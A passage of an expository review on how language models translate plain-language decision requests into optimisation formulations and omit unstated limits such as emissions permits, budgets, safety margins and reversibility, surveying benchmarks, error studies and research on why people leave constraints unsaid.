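# Unstated constraints in optimisation problems written by language models

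## What happens when a language model writes the problem and an optimiser solves it?

Mathematical optimisation uses computation to find the best choice among those that a set of rules allows. It belongs to operations research, a branch of applied mathematics concerned with decisions about limited resources. In *Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models*, Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) count more efficient food deliveries by the United Nations and better radiotherapy for cancer patients among the successes of optimisation. An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the best-scoring option. It cannot start from a request in plain English, so somebody first has to restate the request in symbols and inequalities. For decades, specialists did this work.

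Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now turn a person's ordinary-language description of a decision into a formal problem that an optimiser can solve, a step referred to here as goal extraction. But people leave things out of their descriptions. A manager who asks for the cheapest production plan expects a legal one and will rarely think to say so. An unstated constraint is a limit like this, which the user expects to hold but did not put in the request. If the model does not supply it, the optimiser searches without it, and the "best" plan may break it. The central claim in this subject is that this is the characteristic failure of automated goal extraction.

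### From description to optimum

*Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that shows every stage. A golf course moves its guests in golf carts, which carry four people, and pull carts, which carry one. At most 60% of the carts may be golf carts. The course has to carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. The user supplies only this description.

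The language model uses them to write a formulation, the formal version of the problem. It picks the decision variables, which are the quantities someone can choose. Here they are *x*, the number of golf carts, and *y*, the number of pull carts. The model also picks an objective, the quantity to make as low or as high as possible, which here is the total number of carts. The rest of the formulation consists of constraints, the conditions that any acceptable choice must meet.

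```
minimise    x + y
subject to  4x + y ≥ 80          carry at least 80 guests
            x ≤ 0.6(x + y)       at most 60% golf carts
            x, y ≥ 0 and whole   no negative or fractional carts
```

The feasible region is the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy every constraint. It includes the plan with 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts. A plan with 20 golf carts and no pull carts would carry the same 80 guests with nine fewer vehicles, but it is outside the region because it breaks the 60% rule.

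The model then turns the formulation into solver code, which is about a dozen lines of Python in this example. A solver is an optimiser for problems in this algebraic form, which are called mathematical programs. The golf-cart code calls Gurobi, a commercial solver. When the code runs, the solver returns the status "optimal" and a value of 29, and the user receives that number.

Wasserkrug and colleagues write optimisation problems in the general form "minimise *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 and *h*(*x*) = 0", where *x* now stands for all the decision variables together, *f* is the objective, and *g* and *h* define the constraints. A solution is optimal if it lies in the feasible region and nothing else in the region has a lower *f*. This definition depends only on the formulation, so if the formulation misdescribes the golf course, the solver can still return a genuine optimum of a different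 problem. Wasserkrug and colleagues call such mistakes semantic errors. They list a missing constraint as one example and warn that semantic errors are harder to detect than errors that make a program crash.

How hard the error is to notice depends on which constraint is missing. Without the whole-number requirement, the solver's answer to the golf-cart problem is 28.57 carts, which anybody would query. But if the language model leaves out the 60% rule, the solver returns 20, which looks like a better plan than the correct answer of 29.

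### The plant and its permit

The next example is just as small, and it will come back several times. A plant must make 1,000 units a day at least cost. Line A costs $4 a unit and line B $7. That is the whole request. Write *a* for the daily output of line A and *b* for that of line B, and a competent model would extract this:

```
minimise    4a + 7b              daily cost in dollars
subject to  a + b = 1,000        units made
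            a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0
```

Nobody mentioned that line A emits 2 kg of solvent per unit and line B 0.5 kg, or that the plant's permit allows 1,250 kg a day. The owner knows all of this, and meant:

```
minimise    4a + 7b              daily cost in dollars
subject to  a + b = 1,000        units made
            2a + 0.5b ≤ 1,250    kg of solvent emitted
            a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0
```

The two formulations differ by one line, and a later section solves both. The shorter one transcribes the request without error, with every number in the right place and nothing added. A reader can find its defect only by comparing it with facts that the owner never wrote down.

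### Three kinds of gap

A missing solvent permit is one kind of omission from a formulation, and research papers do not always distinguish it from two others.

The owner did not say that output cannot be negative, either. This is a structural constraint, meaning one that follows from the kind of problem, and every production plan has it. Without it, the solver could schedule 10,000 units on line A and minus 9,000 on line B, at a cost of minus $23,000, and keep lowering the cost in the same way without limit. In practice, it would stop and report that the problem is unbounded. Other structural constraints are easier to overlook. Gurobi's *Modeling*, a guide from the company that makes the solver, gives two examples: a machine cannot process several jobs at once, and a worker has to travel to a site before starting the job there.

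A number can also be missing. Suppose the owner had written only that line B costs more than line A. The objective still needs a figure for B's cost, so anyone who tries to fill it in will notice the gap. The model can ask for the figure, or it can make a silent assumption by putting in a plausible value and treating it as settled.

The permit is a common-sense limit, an unstated constraint that comes from ordinary life, like a budget, a law, a safety margin or the wish to be able to undo a decision. Nothing about splitting 1,000 units between two lines implies that solvent is involved, since another plant could face the same arithmetic and emit none. To supply the limit, a model needs knowledge of factories and the law. That knowledge could suggest a permit but would not provide the figures 2, 0.5 and 1,250, and common-sense limits often have missing numbers like these.

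A rough way to distinguish the solvent permit from the rule against negative output is to ask whether every problem of this kind would have the constraint. No roastery can ship more coffee than it has roasted, but many factories have no solvent permit.

The field's vocabulary blurs this distinction. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, define "implicit constraints" as those that go unstated and "can only be inferred by commonsense reasoning". The permit seems to fit that definition, but their examples, for a coffee company, are that no site roasts more beans than it receives or ships more than it roasts, and that all quantities are non-negative whole numbers. Guan and colleagues also write of implicit requirements, and in their golf-cart problem the requirement to infer is that the number of carts must be a whole number. Even Gurobi's guide calls its machine and travel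 examples "common-sense structural constraints".

All of these are structural constraints in the sense above. Much of the research on "implicit constraints" measures how well models recover constraints of this kind, while the claim about characteristic failure concerns budgets, laws and permits. A high score on structural constraints is weak evidence about how a model handles those. A model could not learn how much a particular plant is allowed to emit from thousands of inventory problems in which stock carries over from one day to the next.

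### From NL4Opt to the systems of 2026

Before language models, people did goal extraction by talking. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a stakeholder explained the problem in the language of the trade and an operations research expert extracted the variables, objective and constraints, which then had to be translated into a modelling language that a solver could read. Wasserkrug and colleagues add that the stakeholder and the expert had to keep talking throughout, often for several rounds. An expert who visited the plant and smelled solvent would presumably have asked about permits.

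Ramamonjison and colleagues, most of them at Huawei in Canada, wanted to automate part of this so that non-experts could use solvers. They ran NL4Opt as a competition at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. Twenty engineers and operations-research experts spent three months writing and annotating the first 600 of its word problems. The finished set had 1,101 problems about sales, advertising, investment, production, transport and science.

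Entrants could attempt two tasks. The first was to tag the phrases in a problem that named a variable, a limit, an objective and so on. The second was to generate the formulation, with the correct tags given. Over 150 teams registered, but only 19 made valid submissions to the tagging task and nine to the formulation task. The best tagger scored 0.939 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.906 for the organisers' baseline. The best formulation system scored 0.899, compared with a baseline of 0.610, on a measure that falls with every objective or constraint that is wrong, missing or superfluous.

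This design tied the task closely to the text because the formulations were built from tagged phrases. A system could earn full marks without knowing anything about permits, and it would have lost marks for adding a permit constraint, which would have counted as superfluous.

The 2022 winners were fairly small models that the teams had trained for the purpose. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 180 publications and divides the work on formulation since then into two branches, one based on prompting and the other on further training.

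One approach is to prompt a language model, and OptiMUS is a well-known example. It splits the job among language-model agents (a formulator, a programmer and an evaluator) and calls a solver to run the resulting code. A later version also retrieves material from an external knowledge base. Another approach is to fine-tune smaller models on optimisation problems. Training examples are expensive, so ORLM generated its own by extending existing problems to new scenarios and rewriting their objectives and constraints.

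Guan and colleagues train their model on final answers, without worked examples. The model writes solver code, the code runs, and the model earns a reward of 1 if the result matches the answer on file and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus for correct formatting. In the plant example, if whoever prepared the answer had ignored the permit, a model that included it would reach a different optimum and earn 0 for its answer.

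By October 2026 some systems had become simpler. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a single model with no extra training. In a loop called OptiCycle, the model writes code, runs it, reads the output or error message, and revises. OptiState also has the model keep a written formulation in five parts (sets, parameters, variables, objective, constraints), which it can edit as it goes. With a nine-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 46.47% when the model wrote its code in one attempt, 65.21% with OptiCycle and 67.52% with OptiState.

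OptiState reached 92.66% on the NL4Opt problems. This score is not comparable with the competition's 0.899, because Luo and colleagues check only whether the final answer is right, while the competition compared formulations piece by piece. Still, a small model now gets most of these textbook problems right. It does worse on harder sets, scoring 47.19% on IndustryOR, which draws on industrial cases, and 33.81% on OptMATH. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so these figures do not show the limits of the strongest models of 2026.

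Benchmark problems also differ from what a manager might type. Wasserkrug and colleagues complained that every system they reviewed needed a fairly precise description to work from. Their example of a realistic request, based on a real case, comes from a company that wants the best locations for bike-rental hubs where drivers can leave their cars. The company wants to maximise the number of users and minimise the kilometres driven in the city. The request includes no budget or maximum number of hubs.

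### Who uses them

Commercial use is recent and, according to surveys, still modest. In a survey of commercial optimisation users published in September 2025, Gurobi (2025) found that 6% combined optimisation with generative AI, 24% were experimenting, and 30% were interested but had not started. About half (51%) thought generative AI could add value by generating models or helping with code, and 41% named data preparation or framing the problem. In July 2026 Gurobi launched specialised AI agents meant to make optimisation more accessible. Its next survey, announced that October, found that the use of generative AI was increasing (Gurobi, 2026).

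Microsoft built OptiMind, a model that translates business problems into formulations a solver can use. It released the model to the public in January 2026 as an experimental preview (*OptiMind*, 2026). The model has 20 billion parameters and, according to Microsoft, is small enough to run on a user's own device, so business data can stay there.

A beverage-bottling plant in the American Midwest tried OptiMind with Sight Machine, a company that sells AI for factories. Microsoft's *OptiMind: When the system meets the floor* (2026) reports that non-productive time fell from 29.7 hours a week in the original schedule to 5.9 in the optimised one, and that answers usually came back within 30 to 90 seconds. These are the vendor's own figures for one site. The team began with a core formulation of how the plant operated and used the system to explore variations on it, such as a machine going down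 or a shift in demand. Any limits in the core formulation could carry over from one question to the next, which is much safer than extracting a new problem from each request.

In Gurobi's 2025 survey, 77% of respondents worked in organisations with more than one optimisation professional, so they usually have a colleague who can check a formulation. A survey of that kind doesn't cover the people NL4Opt was intended for, who have a decision to make but no such colleague.

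## Which limits do people leave unstated, and why?

When people make a request in ordinary language, they tend to leave out legal limits (such as the solvent permit), budgets, safety margins and the ability to undo a decision. Standard mathematics can express all four as constraints, but reversibility can take a much larger formulation than a budget, which takes one line.

### Four limits and their mathematics

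A budget is the easiest. A parent asks for the set of party activities that the children will enjoy most. Let *x*[*j*] be 1 if the party includes activity *j* and 0 if it does not, and let *c*[*j*] be the price of that activity. The parent's unstated budget *B* is then a cap on a sum of costs:

```
c[1]x[1] + c[2]x[2] + ... + c[n]x[n] ≤ B
```

The budget cap uses variables already in the formulation, so only the prices and *B* are missing. Without the cap, the best party includes everything that fits into the afternoon. A missing budget does less harm when the objective is to minimise cost. The plant's owner asked for the cheapest plan, so a cap would matter only if that plan cost more than the owner could pay.

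Some laws are caps too. A courier firm that asks for the earliest possible deliveries expects its drivers to stay within their legal hours, which is *h*[*d*] ≤ *H* for every driver *d*. Others are yes/no rules. If only licensed drivers may carry gas canisters, the formulation can set *y*[*d*] = 0 for every driver without a licence, where *y*[*d*] is 1 if driver *d* takes the canisters. A conditional rule needs slightly more. Perhaps vans may enter the city centre at night only if the firm holds a permit. Let *n* be the number of night deliveries, let *z* be 1 if the firm holds the permit and 0 if it does not, and let *M* be a number larger than *n* could ever be:

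```
n ≤ M × z        z is 0 or 1
```

When *z* is 0, the right-hand side is zero, so there can be no night deliveries. When *z* is 1, the constraint has no effect.

A safety limit has to allow for things turning out worse than expected. Somebody asks for as many planters as possible on a balcony rail that holds 200 kg. The planters weigh 10 kg each on average, but the weight varies with the rain. Simple division gives 20 planters. A careful person would leave a margin of, say, 50 kg, which brings the number down to 15. The alternative is to require a probability of staying safe, which specialists call a chance constraint:

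```
P(total weight ≤ 200 kg) ≥ 0.999
```

This takes more knowledge than a margin does. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg, 20 planters would overload the rail half the time. If each planter's weight varied independently of the others, 17 would meet the 99.9% requirement. But rain soaks all the planters at once, and if their weights rise and fall together, only 12 would. People planning a balcony garden won't say how closely the weights are correlated.

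Reversibility is the hardest of the four to write. "Free up as much space on my laptop as you can" is an everyday request that omits it. The user expects to be able to get back anything that turns out to matter. Let *s*[0] be the state of the laptop before the clean-up, *x* the clean-up, and *f* the rule by which an action changes the state. The constraint is that some series of recovery steps *u*[1], ..., *u*[*T*] exists that restores the earlier state at a cost of no more than *R*:

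```
s[1]   = f(s[0], x)                  state after the clean-up
s[t+1] = f(s[t], u[t])               for t = 1, ..., T
s[T+1] = s[0]                        the earlier state is back
cost(u[1]) + ... + cost(u[T]) ≤ R    recovery is affordable
```

A budget, a law or a safety margin can usually be checked against the plan itself, but reversibility depends on what somebody could do afterwards. The formulation therefore needs later time steps, with variables for a recovery that nobody intends to carry out. Somebody also has to choose *T* and *R* and decide what counts as the earlier state, for example that the user will want the photos back but not the temporary files. The plant's formulation covers a single day, so it could not have included the cost of buying line B back if the request had also allowed its sale.

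Sometimes a one-line constraint works as a shortcut. For example, "Delete only files that have a copy elsewhere" can be written as *x*[*i*] ≤ *k*[*i*], where *x*[*i*] is 1 if the clean-up deletes file *i* and *k*[*i*] is 1 if a copy exists. But whoever writes that line has already worked out what recovering a file would involve.

### Limits that need a new variable

The permit in the plant example needs no new decision variable, because emissions are 2*a* + 0.5*b* and the two output variables already determine them. The formulation lacks only the data. A modeller could define *e* = 2*a* + 0.5*b* to make the constraint easier to read, but *e* would not be a separate decision.

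That changes if the plant can trap solvent in filters, at a cost of $1 per kilogram. The amount trapped, *k*, is a new decision, and the permit now applies to what is left:

```
minimise    4a + 7b + k
subject to  a + b = 1,000
            2a + 0.5b − k ≤ 1,250
            0 ≤ k ≤ 2a + 0.5b
            a, b ≥ 0
```

Nobody could write this permit correctly without *k*, because keeping the old constraint would forbid plans that the filters make legal, and dropping it would allow illegal plans.

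A ban on running line A at night is an even clearer case. The variables *a* and *b* are units made per day, regardless of the hour, so no inequality in *a* and *b* can express the ban. The modeller has to split *a* into daytime and night-time output, set the night-time part to zero and add a limit on how much the line can make during the day.

Users are unlikely to know which limits are easy to add. *LAPPI* (2025), which describes a system that helps non-experts set up optimisation problems with a language model, warns that a request such as a strict time constraint can seem like a slight tweak but turn the problem into one that the chosen solver can't handle. For example, the system might one day accommodate the wish "I want to have an early lunch". This is just one more preference to a traveller, but handling it would mean adding arrival times to a planner that only chooses which places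 to visit.

### Leaving out what a listener would infer

The philosopher Paul Grice offered a general account of why speakers leave things out. He proposed that people in conversation assume they are cooperating, and he set out maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. Under the maxim of quantity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives it, a speaker should be as informative as required and no more. In one of Grice's examples, a driver low on gas is told that there is a station around the corner. The speaker need not add that the station is open, since the driver will assume so.

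If an owner asked an experienced plant manager for "the cheapest legal plan", the word "legal" would be unnecessary because the manager would already assume it. It could even confuse the manager by suggesting that somebody had proposed an illegal plan.

*Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements* (2012), a paper on software requirements, has a more formal version of this idea. It treats a client's implicit assumptions as defaults in Reiter's default logic, where a conclusion stands unless something contradicts it. The owner assumes by default that plans are legal unless somebody mentions an exception, whereas a formulation allows every plan, legal or not, that no constraint rules out.

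Requirements engineers, who establish what a piece of software has to do, have long struggled with tacit knowledge. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), experts leave out information they consider common sense, and they cannot consciously reflect on some of what they know about their work.

*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) reports a survey, conducted in 2014 and 2015, that asked 228 organisations in ten countries to choose their five most critical problems from a list of 21. The most common choice was "Incomplete and/or hidden requirements", which 109 organisations (48%) picked and 43 considered a major cause of project failure. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) analyses the Austrian and Brazilian parts of the survey separately. In Austria, 9 of the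 14 respondents chose the problem and five ranked it first.

The survey category is broad, though. A requirement can be incomplete because the team ran out of time or because the client had not yet decided. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, identified tacit knowledge as a challenge but noted that none of the earlier studies it used for comparison had done so. The 48% is good evidence that missing requirements are a common problem in software, but it doesn't measure how many were left out because they seemed too obvious to mention.

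Grice's account also relies on the listener to infer what the speaker leaves unstated, which even human experts often fail to do. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance programmers to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site. Anybody who works in security would regard safe password storage as an obvious part of that job. After excluding one programmer who had suspected a study, the researchers found that 13 of the 21 whose task description asked for secure storage provided it in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 whose description did not mention security.

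Ten of the programmers thought the client should have put security in the task description. One asked, "can you tell me where is it written?" Of the 18 who received a follow-up request, 12 then produced a solution that the researchers counted as secure, so most knew enough to do better. A client who leaves out an obvious limit therefore takes a risk even with someone who has the relevant skills.

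People trust language models in the same way. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the standing instructions that developers write for applications built on these models. They observe that developers expect a model to fill gaps in the instructions with common sense, as a person would. A later section covers how often models do so.

### Limits that do not come to mind

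The maxim of quantity can't explain every omission. A language model can't infer that this plant's permit limits emissions to 1,250 kg, so a cooperative owner should have mentioned it. Perhaps the owner didn't think of it. If the plant usually makes 400 units a day on line A and 600 on line B, it emits 1,100 kg a day, and nobody there has had to worry about the permit for years.

Psychologists have found that people consider only a small part of what they could do. *How We Know What Not To Think*, a review of work across the cognitive sciences, concludes that people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports that adults often treat immoral and irrational events as impossible by default.

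Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) describes an experiment in which online participants read about people with a problem to solve and judged whether particular solutions, such as a mugging, were possible. Participants who had to wait before answering called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible, while those who had to answer within 1.5 seconds called as many as half impossible. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data.

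A mugging is very different from a breach of a solvent permit, and nobody in these experiments had to write down constraints. Still, the experiments suggest that people may leave out a legal limit because they never consider an illegal plan and so see no need to rule it out, and not only as a courtesy to the listener.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested something closer to goal extraction. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision, then showed them a longer list and asked them to tick whatever was relevant. In the first study, 62 students considered their recent choice of a business school. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of those unaided. Seventy-one percent of the students had missed at least one of their own five highest-ranked objectives.

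More time to think did not help much. In a later study, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to list their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They then ticked an average of 14.8 objectives on a checklist, 7.9 of which they had left off their own lists. Their ratings suggest that this gap did not arise mainly because the checklist tempted them to tick things they hardly cared about. On a nine-point scale of importance, they gave the missed objectives 6.8 on average and their own 7.4, while a bogus objective that the researchers had added received 2.9.

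The items in this study were objectives to pursue rather than constraints to respect, though the two overlap in practice. One item on the internship list was that the company sponsors visas for work in the United States, and some foreign students cannot legally take a job there without sponsorship. People may well remember hard limits better than goals, because breaking a limit has consequences. But the study does show that people can know a great deal about a decision, care about the result and still write down less than half of what matters to them. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports follow-up experiments in which people listed more objectives when they saw the names of categories, or when the researchers challenged them and warned that important objectives were missing, so people can evidently recall some of what they leave out.

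### Not knowing what the formulation needs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*, give "I want to maximize revenue through car production" as an example of what a stakeholder might first say to an analyst. The stakeholder leaves out factory capacity, budget and emissions law, which is fine if a competent analyst will ask about them. Someone who types the same sentence into an automated system may not realise that the system won't ask.

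The omissions can be technical. Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, point out that somebody who asks for the cheapest production plan might leave out the cost of overtime, the available capacity, the penalty for unmet demand or a minimum level of service. The user may not realise that these details change the mathematical problem. Conversational maxims do little to explain such omissions, because the user isn't relying on the listener to infer anything.

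Sadeghi and colleagues assume that users can supply a missing value once a system asks a concrete question. That will often be true of overtime rates, but it may not be true of a permit, which the person making the request may never have seen. As Gurobi notes in its modelling guide, knowledge of a business process is usually scattered across an organisation, and more of it enters the problem statement as more stakeholders review the solution. At the plant, the environmental officer may know the 1,250 kg figure while the production planner knows only that there is some sort of permit.

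Language models may also have trouble with tacit knowledge. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) calls it the "unknown knowns" and argues that needs people neither speak nor write down are unlikely to appear in training data, so models will probably answer questions about them poorly. This argument is convincing for the figure of 1,250 kg, but much weaker for the fact that factories tend to need emissions permits, because regulators, lawyers and engineers have written about those at length.

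### The limits people do state

A good explanation of why people omit some limits should also account for the ones they mention. Someone with only $300 for a weekend away will probably say so. The maxim of quantity predicts this because a listener could not guess the figure. The idea that people state what comes to mind also predicts it, because a traveller on a tight budget thinks of it whenever they look at a hotel. A comfortable budget is easier to forget, and a listener can assume that the traveller doesn't want to spend a year's salary.

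Research on how people describe objects supports this, though only by analogy. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes found in *On the role of object knowledge in reference production* that speakers were more likely to mention an object's colour the less typical that colour was. They mentioned colour more often for a blue pepper, for example, than for a red tomato. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky likewise note in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical* that people are more likely to talk about a purple carrot than an orange one.

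Yang and colleagues give the example of a developer who prompts a trip advisor to consider the user's budget, travel dates and interests, but leaves out legal reminders about visas and safety warnings about the weather. This fits the explanation well, because budgets differ between travellers and affect nearly every trip, while visas matter only for certain border crossings. But the researchers chose the prompt to illustrate omissions, so it can't show how common the pattern is. None of these studies counted how often people mention budgets, laws, safety margins or reversibility when they ask for an optimal plan.

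The two explanations make different predictions about a limit that is unusual but nobody has come close to, like the solvent permit. People who follow the maxim of quantity should mention it to a listener who could not know it, while people who mention only what comes to mind will leave it out. The results from the business students favour the second prediction, since those students forgot things about themselves that no listener could have inferred. If the same is true of constraints, people who write longer and more careful requests will still tend to include the limits that past plans have run into and miss the ones that only an unfamiliar plan would reach.

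Developers often find the remaining limits by trial and error. Yang and colleagues describe how developers commonly start with a short prompt, look for behaviour that violates their expectations and add instructions to prevent it. This works for the children's party, because a parent who sees the price of the pony rides can add a budget and ask again. It works badly when the unstated limit is that changes must be reversible, because the person who wanted more space on a laptop may discover the missing constraint only when they look for a photo that has been deleted.

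## How often do constraints go missing from the formulations models write?

Small language models often omit constraints when they write a formulation, and stronger models do so less often. Researchers usually measure this with benchmark problems, whose descriptions contain nearly everything the formulation needs. These counts are therefore good evidence of how well models extract constraints from a description, but weak evidence of whether they would include a constraint that nobody mentioned, such as the limit in a solvent permit.

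### Two counts of modelling errors

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for semantic errors in solver code and tries to correct them. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, writes the code. The researchers trained a second small model to score how well the code matches the problem description. If the score is 0.6 or lower, GPT-4.1 Nano tries again, first choosing a modelling strategy, then writing the mathematical model and finally the code. The system explores several options at each stage and picks the code that scores best.

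The system still got 40 problems wrong on three difficult benchmarks, IndustryOR, ComplexLP and ComplexOR. The researchers traced 28 of these errors to the mathematical model, nine to the modelling strategy and three to the code. Fifteen of the 28 modelling errors were in the constraints, seven in the decision variables, four in the objective and two in the parameters. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that the benchmarks had 171 problems in total, so constraint errors led to wrong answers on about 9% of them.

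In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted far more errors and found a different pattern. They gave 484 problems to thirteen language models, which produced 6,292 outputs, each with a formulation and solver code. Operations research experts compared every output with an expert-certified reference solution and marked errors in four categories. One output could have errors in several categories. A third of the outputs (2,084) had at least one error.

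| Category | Outputs with an error | Share of all outputs | How a limit could be lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1,126 | 17.9% | The number of trucks can be a fraction |
| Implementation | 675 | 10.7% | The formulation has a constraint that the code leaves out |
| Constraints | 571 | 9.1% | Nothing caps how much a warehouse ships |
| Objective | 92 | 1.5% | A minimum safety stock becomes a penalty that the solver can choose to pay |

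In the mathematical models that Zhou and colleagues examined, constraints caused about twice as many errors as variables did. Li and colleagues found roughly the reverse.

### Why the counts disagree

The two teams used very different problems. Of the 484 problems in OptArgus, 438 came from NL4Opt, ReSocratic and the easy part of the MAMO benchmark, all of which Zhou and colleagues class as standard rather than complex. A short word problem about trucks and vans has few constraints to get wrong, but the formulation still has to restrict the number of trucks to whole numbers.

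They also defined errors differently. Zhou and colleagues looked only at problems where the final value was wrong, while the experts in OptArgus read the formulation even when the value was right. Suppose the golf course from the first section had to carry 84 guests instead of 80. The best plan would then be 18 golf carts and 12 pull carts, with or without the whole-number requirement. A model that left out the requirement would still return the right answer, 30 carts, so its mistake would appear in the OptArgus count but not in the SemOPT one. In OptArgus, 580 of the 2,084 faulty outputs had the right value.

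SemOPT's breakdown also covers only the 40 errors that the full system failed to fix. GPT-4.1 Nano on its own got about 97 of the 171 problems wrong, judging by the accuracies in the paper. The scoring model was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and Zhou and colleagues made some of the incorrect ones by allowing fractions where a variable had to be whole, removing a bound or deleting a constraint. The system may therefore have been especially good at fixing simple errors of these types, which would leave harder errors over-represented among the 40.

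Even the ranking of error types within SemOPT is uncertain. The system defines its decision variables when it chooses a modelling strategy, so some of the nine strategy errors may be errors in the variables. If all nine were, variables would account for 16 errors and constraints for 15.

The choice of models also matters, and a different selection could easily have changed the order of the error totals in OptArgus. Nine of its thirteen models were general-purpose, and the other four had extra training in optimisation. The general-purpose models made errors in the variables in 18% of their outputs and in the constraints in only 5%, compared with 17% and 18% for the specialised models. One specialised model, ORLM, made constraint errors in 34% of its outputs and produced 163 of the study's 571 constraint errors. Qwen3-4b, a small model, produced 397 of the 675 implementation errors.

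The results for individual models are more useful than the totals to a user with a simple, well-described problem and a capable general-purpose model. Constraint errors appeared in 4.1% of outputs from DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.5% from Kimi-K2.5 and 3.1% from Qwen3.5-Plus. Errors in the variables were more common, at 14.3%, 9.5% and 17.1% respectively.

### Lost limits in other categories

Constraint errors include inequalities written the wrong way round, sums over the wrong set of customers and limits that are too strict, as well as missing constraints. The case study in SemOPT shows a limit that was too strict. The problem description implied but did not state that a company could meet unmet demand in a later period. GPT-4.1 Nano's direct attempt used the standard rule that stock can't fall below zero, which ruled out plans the company would have accepted. This counts as a failure to recover an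 implicit requirement, although the model's mistake was to add a limit.

Conversely, experts may classify a lost limit as an error in the variables. Optimisation software usually lets a programmer set a variable's type and range when creating it, so a requirement such as "a whole number between 0 and 40" may never appear in the list of constraints. Li and colleagues give the example of an employee's weekly hours, which must lie between 0 and 40. If the formulation requires only that the hours are not negative, the solver can schedule a 90-hour week. This mistake has the same effect on the feasible region as deleting a constraint. A limit on working hours may also come from the law, so the user could well have taken it for granted.

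The experts did not record how many of the 1,126 variable errors were lost limits. Li and colleagues had listed 83 specific error types, 18 of them for variables, but they used only four broad categories for the 6,292 outputs because finer labels would have been slower to assign and less reliable. Four of the 18 types concern the values that a variable may take, and one of those four is the opposite of a lost limit, adding a whole-number requirement where fractions are fine. Most of the other 14 types, such as using one variable for a whole year's production when the problem needs one for each month, have little to do with limits.

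Many of the 1,126 were probably missing whole-number requirements. Most of the problems were short, which leaves few opportunities for more complicated mistakes, and a formulation can easily omit the requirement that the number of trucks be whole and still give the right value. But this is a guess, and the published counts can't confirm it.

They do provide an upper limit. Even if every error in the variables, constraints and objective were a missing constraint, fewer than 29% of the formulations would have one. The true share must be much lower, since all three categories include other mistakes.

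### Precision and recall

A direct way to measure missing constraints is to compare a model's list with the correct one. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, do this with two standard measures:

```
precision = correct constraints written / all constraints written
recall    = correct constraints written / all constraints in the reference
```

Low precision means that the model wrote constraints that do not belong, and low recall means that it left some out.

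The plant's intended formulation has four constraints, including the two that rule out negative output. A model that works only from the owner's request omits the permit constraint but writes the other three. Its precision is 3/3, or 1, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. If it also invented a cap of 600 units on line A, its precision would fall to 3/4 and its recall would stay the same.

But the recall is 0.75 only if the reference includes the permit. If the reference were based on the owner's request alone, the same formulation would score 1 on both precision and recall, and adding the permit would lower a model's precision to 0.75, much as it would have lost marks in NL4Opt.

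Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two much smaller models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Math 7B, on four textbook problems, using six different prompts per problem. GPT-5 recovered every constraint in 19 of its 24 attempts. Four of the other five were on the hardest problem, scheduling aircraft landings, where GPT-5 found 75% of the constraints and only partly enforced the rules that keep aircraft apart. The fifth was on a diet problem. The paper's results table gives GPT-5 a recall of 0.40 for that prompt, although the text describes its recall on the problem as perfect. The smaller models did worse, with recall as low as 0.50 for DeepSeek Math and 0.33 for LLaMA.

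The missing constraints that Refai and Ahmed identify are structural. DeepSeek Math sometimes left out the rule that a diet can't contain a negative amount of food, or that an aircraft is either assigned to a route or not. Four problems are too few to estimate how often models omit such constraints in general, but the results suggest that GPT-5 rarely omits constraints from familiar textbook problems.

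Recall also treats all constraints as equally important. When DeepSeek Math left out the constraint that amounts of food can't be negative, the cheapest diet still cost the same, because negative amounts couldn't help meet the nutritional requirements at a lower cost in that problem. Leaving out a separation rule between landing aircraft is far more serious, but it lowers recall in the same way.

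Precision has a similar weakness. LLaMA lost marks on a packing problem for stating that the number of each item can't be negative, which was redundant but harmless because it had already said that the number must be 0 or 1. Reference formulations can also be wrong. In a separate check of 100 problems, Zhou and colleagues found one that allowed fractions of a truck. Their own system had sensibly added a requirement for whole trucks, but the automatic comparison marked it as a mismatch.

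### Unusual constraints

Models seem to have more trouble with constraints that a textbook version of the problem does not include. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *OPT-Engine* by changing one aspect of a problem at a time. Their software generates problems of ten standard types at different sizes and uses a solver to find the correct answers. They describe changes to three of these types: finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, packing the most valuable items into a backpack, and deciding how much stock to order each day.

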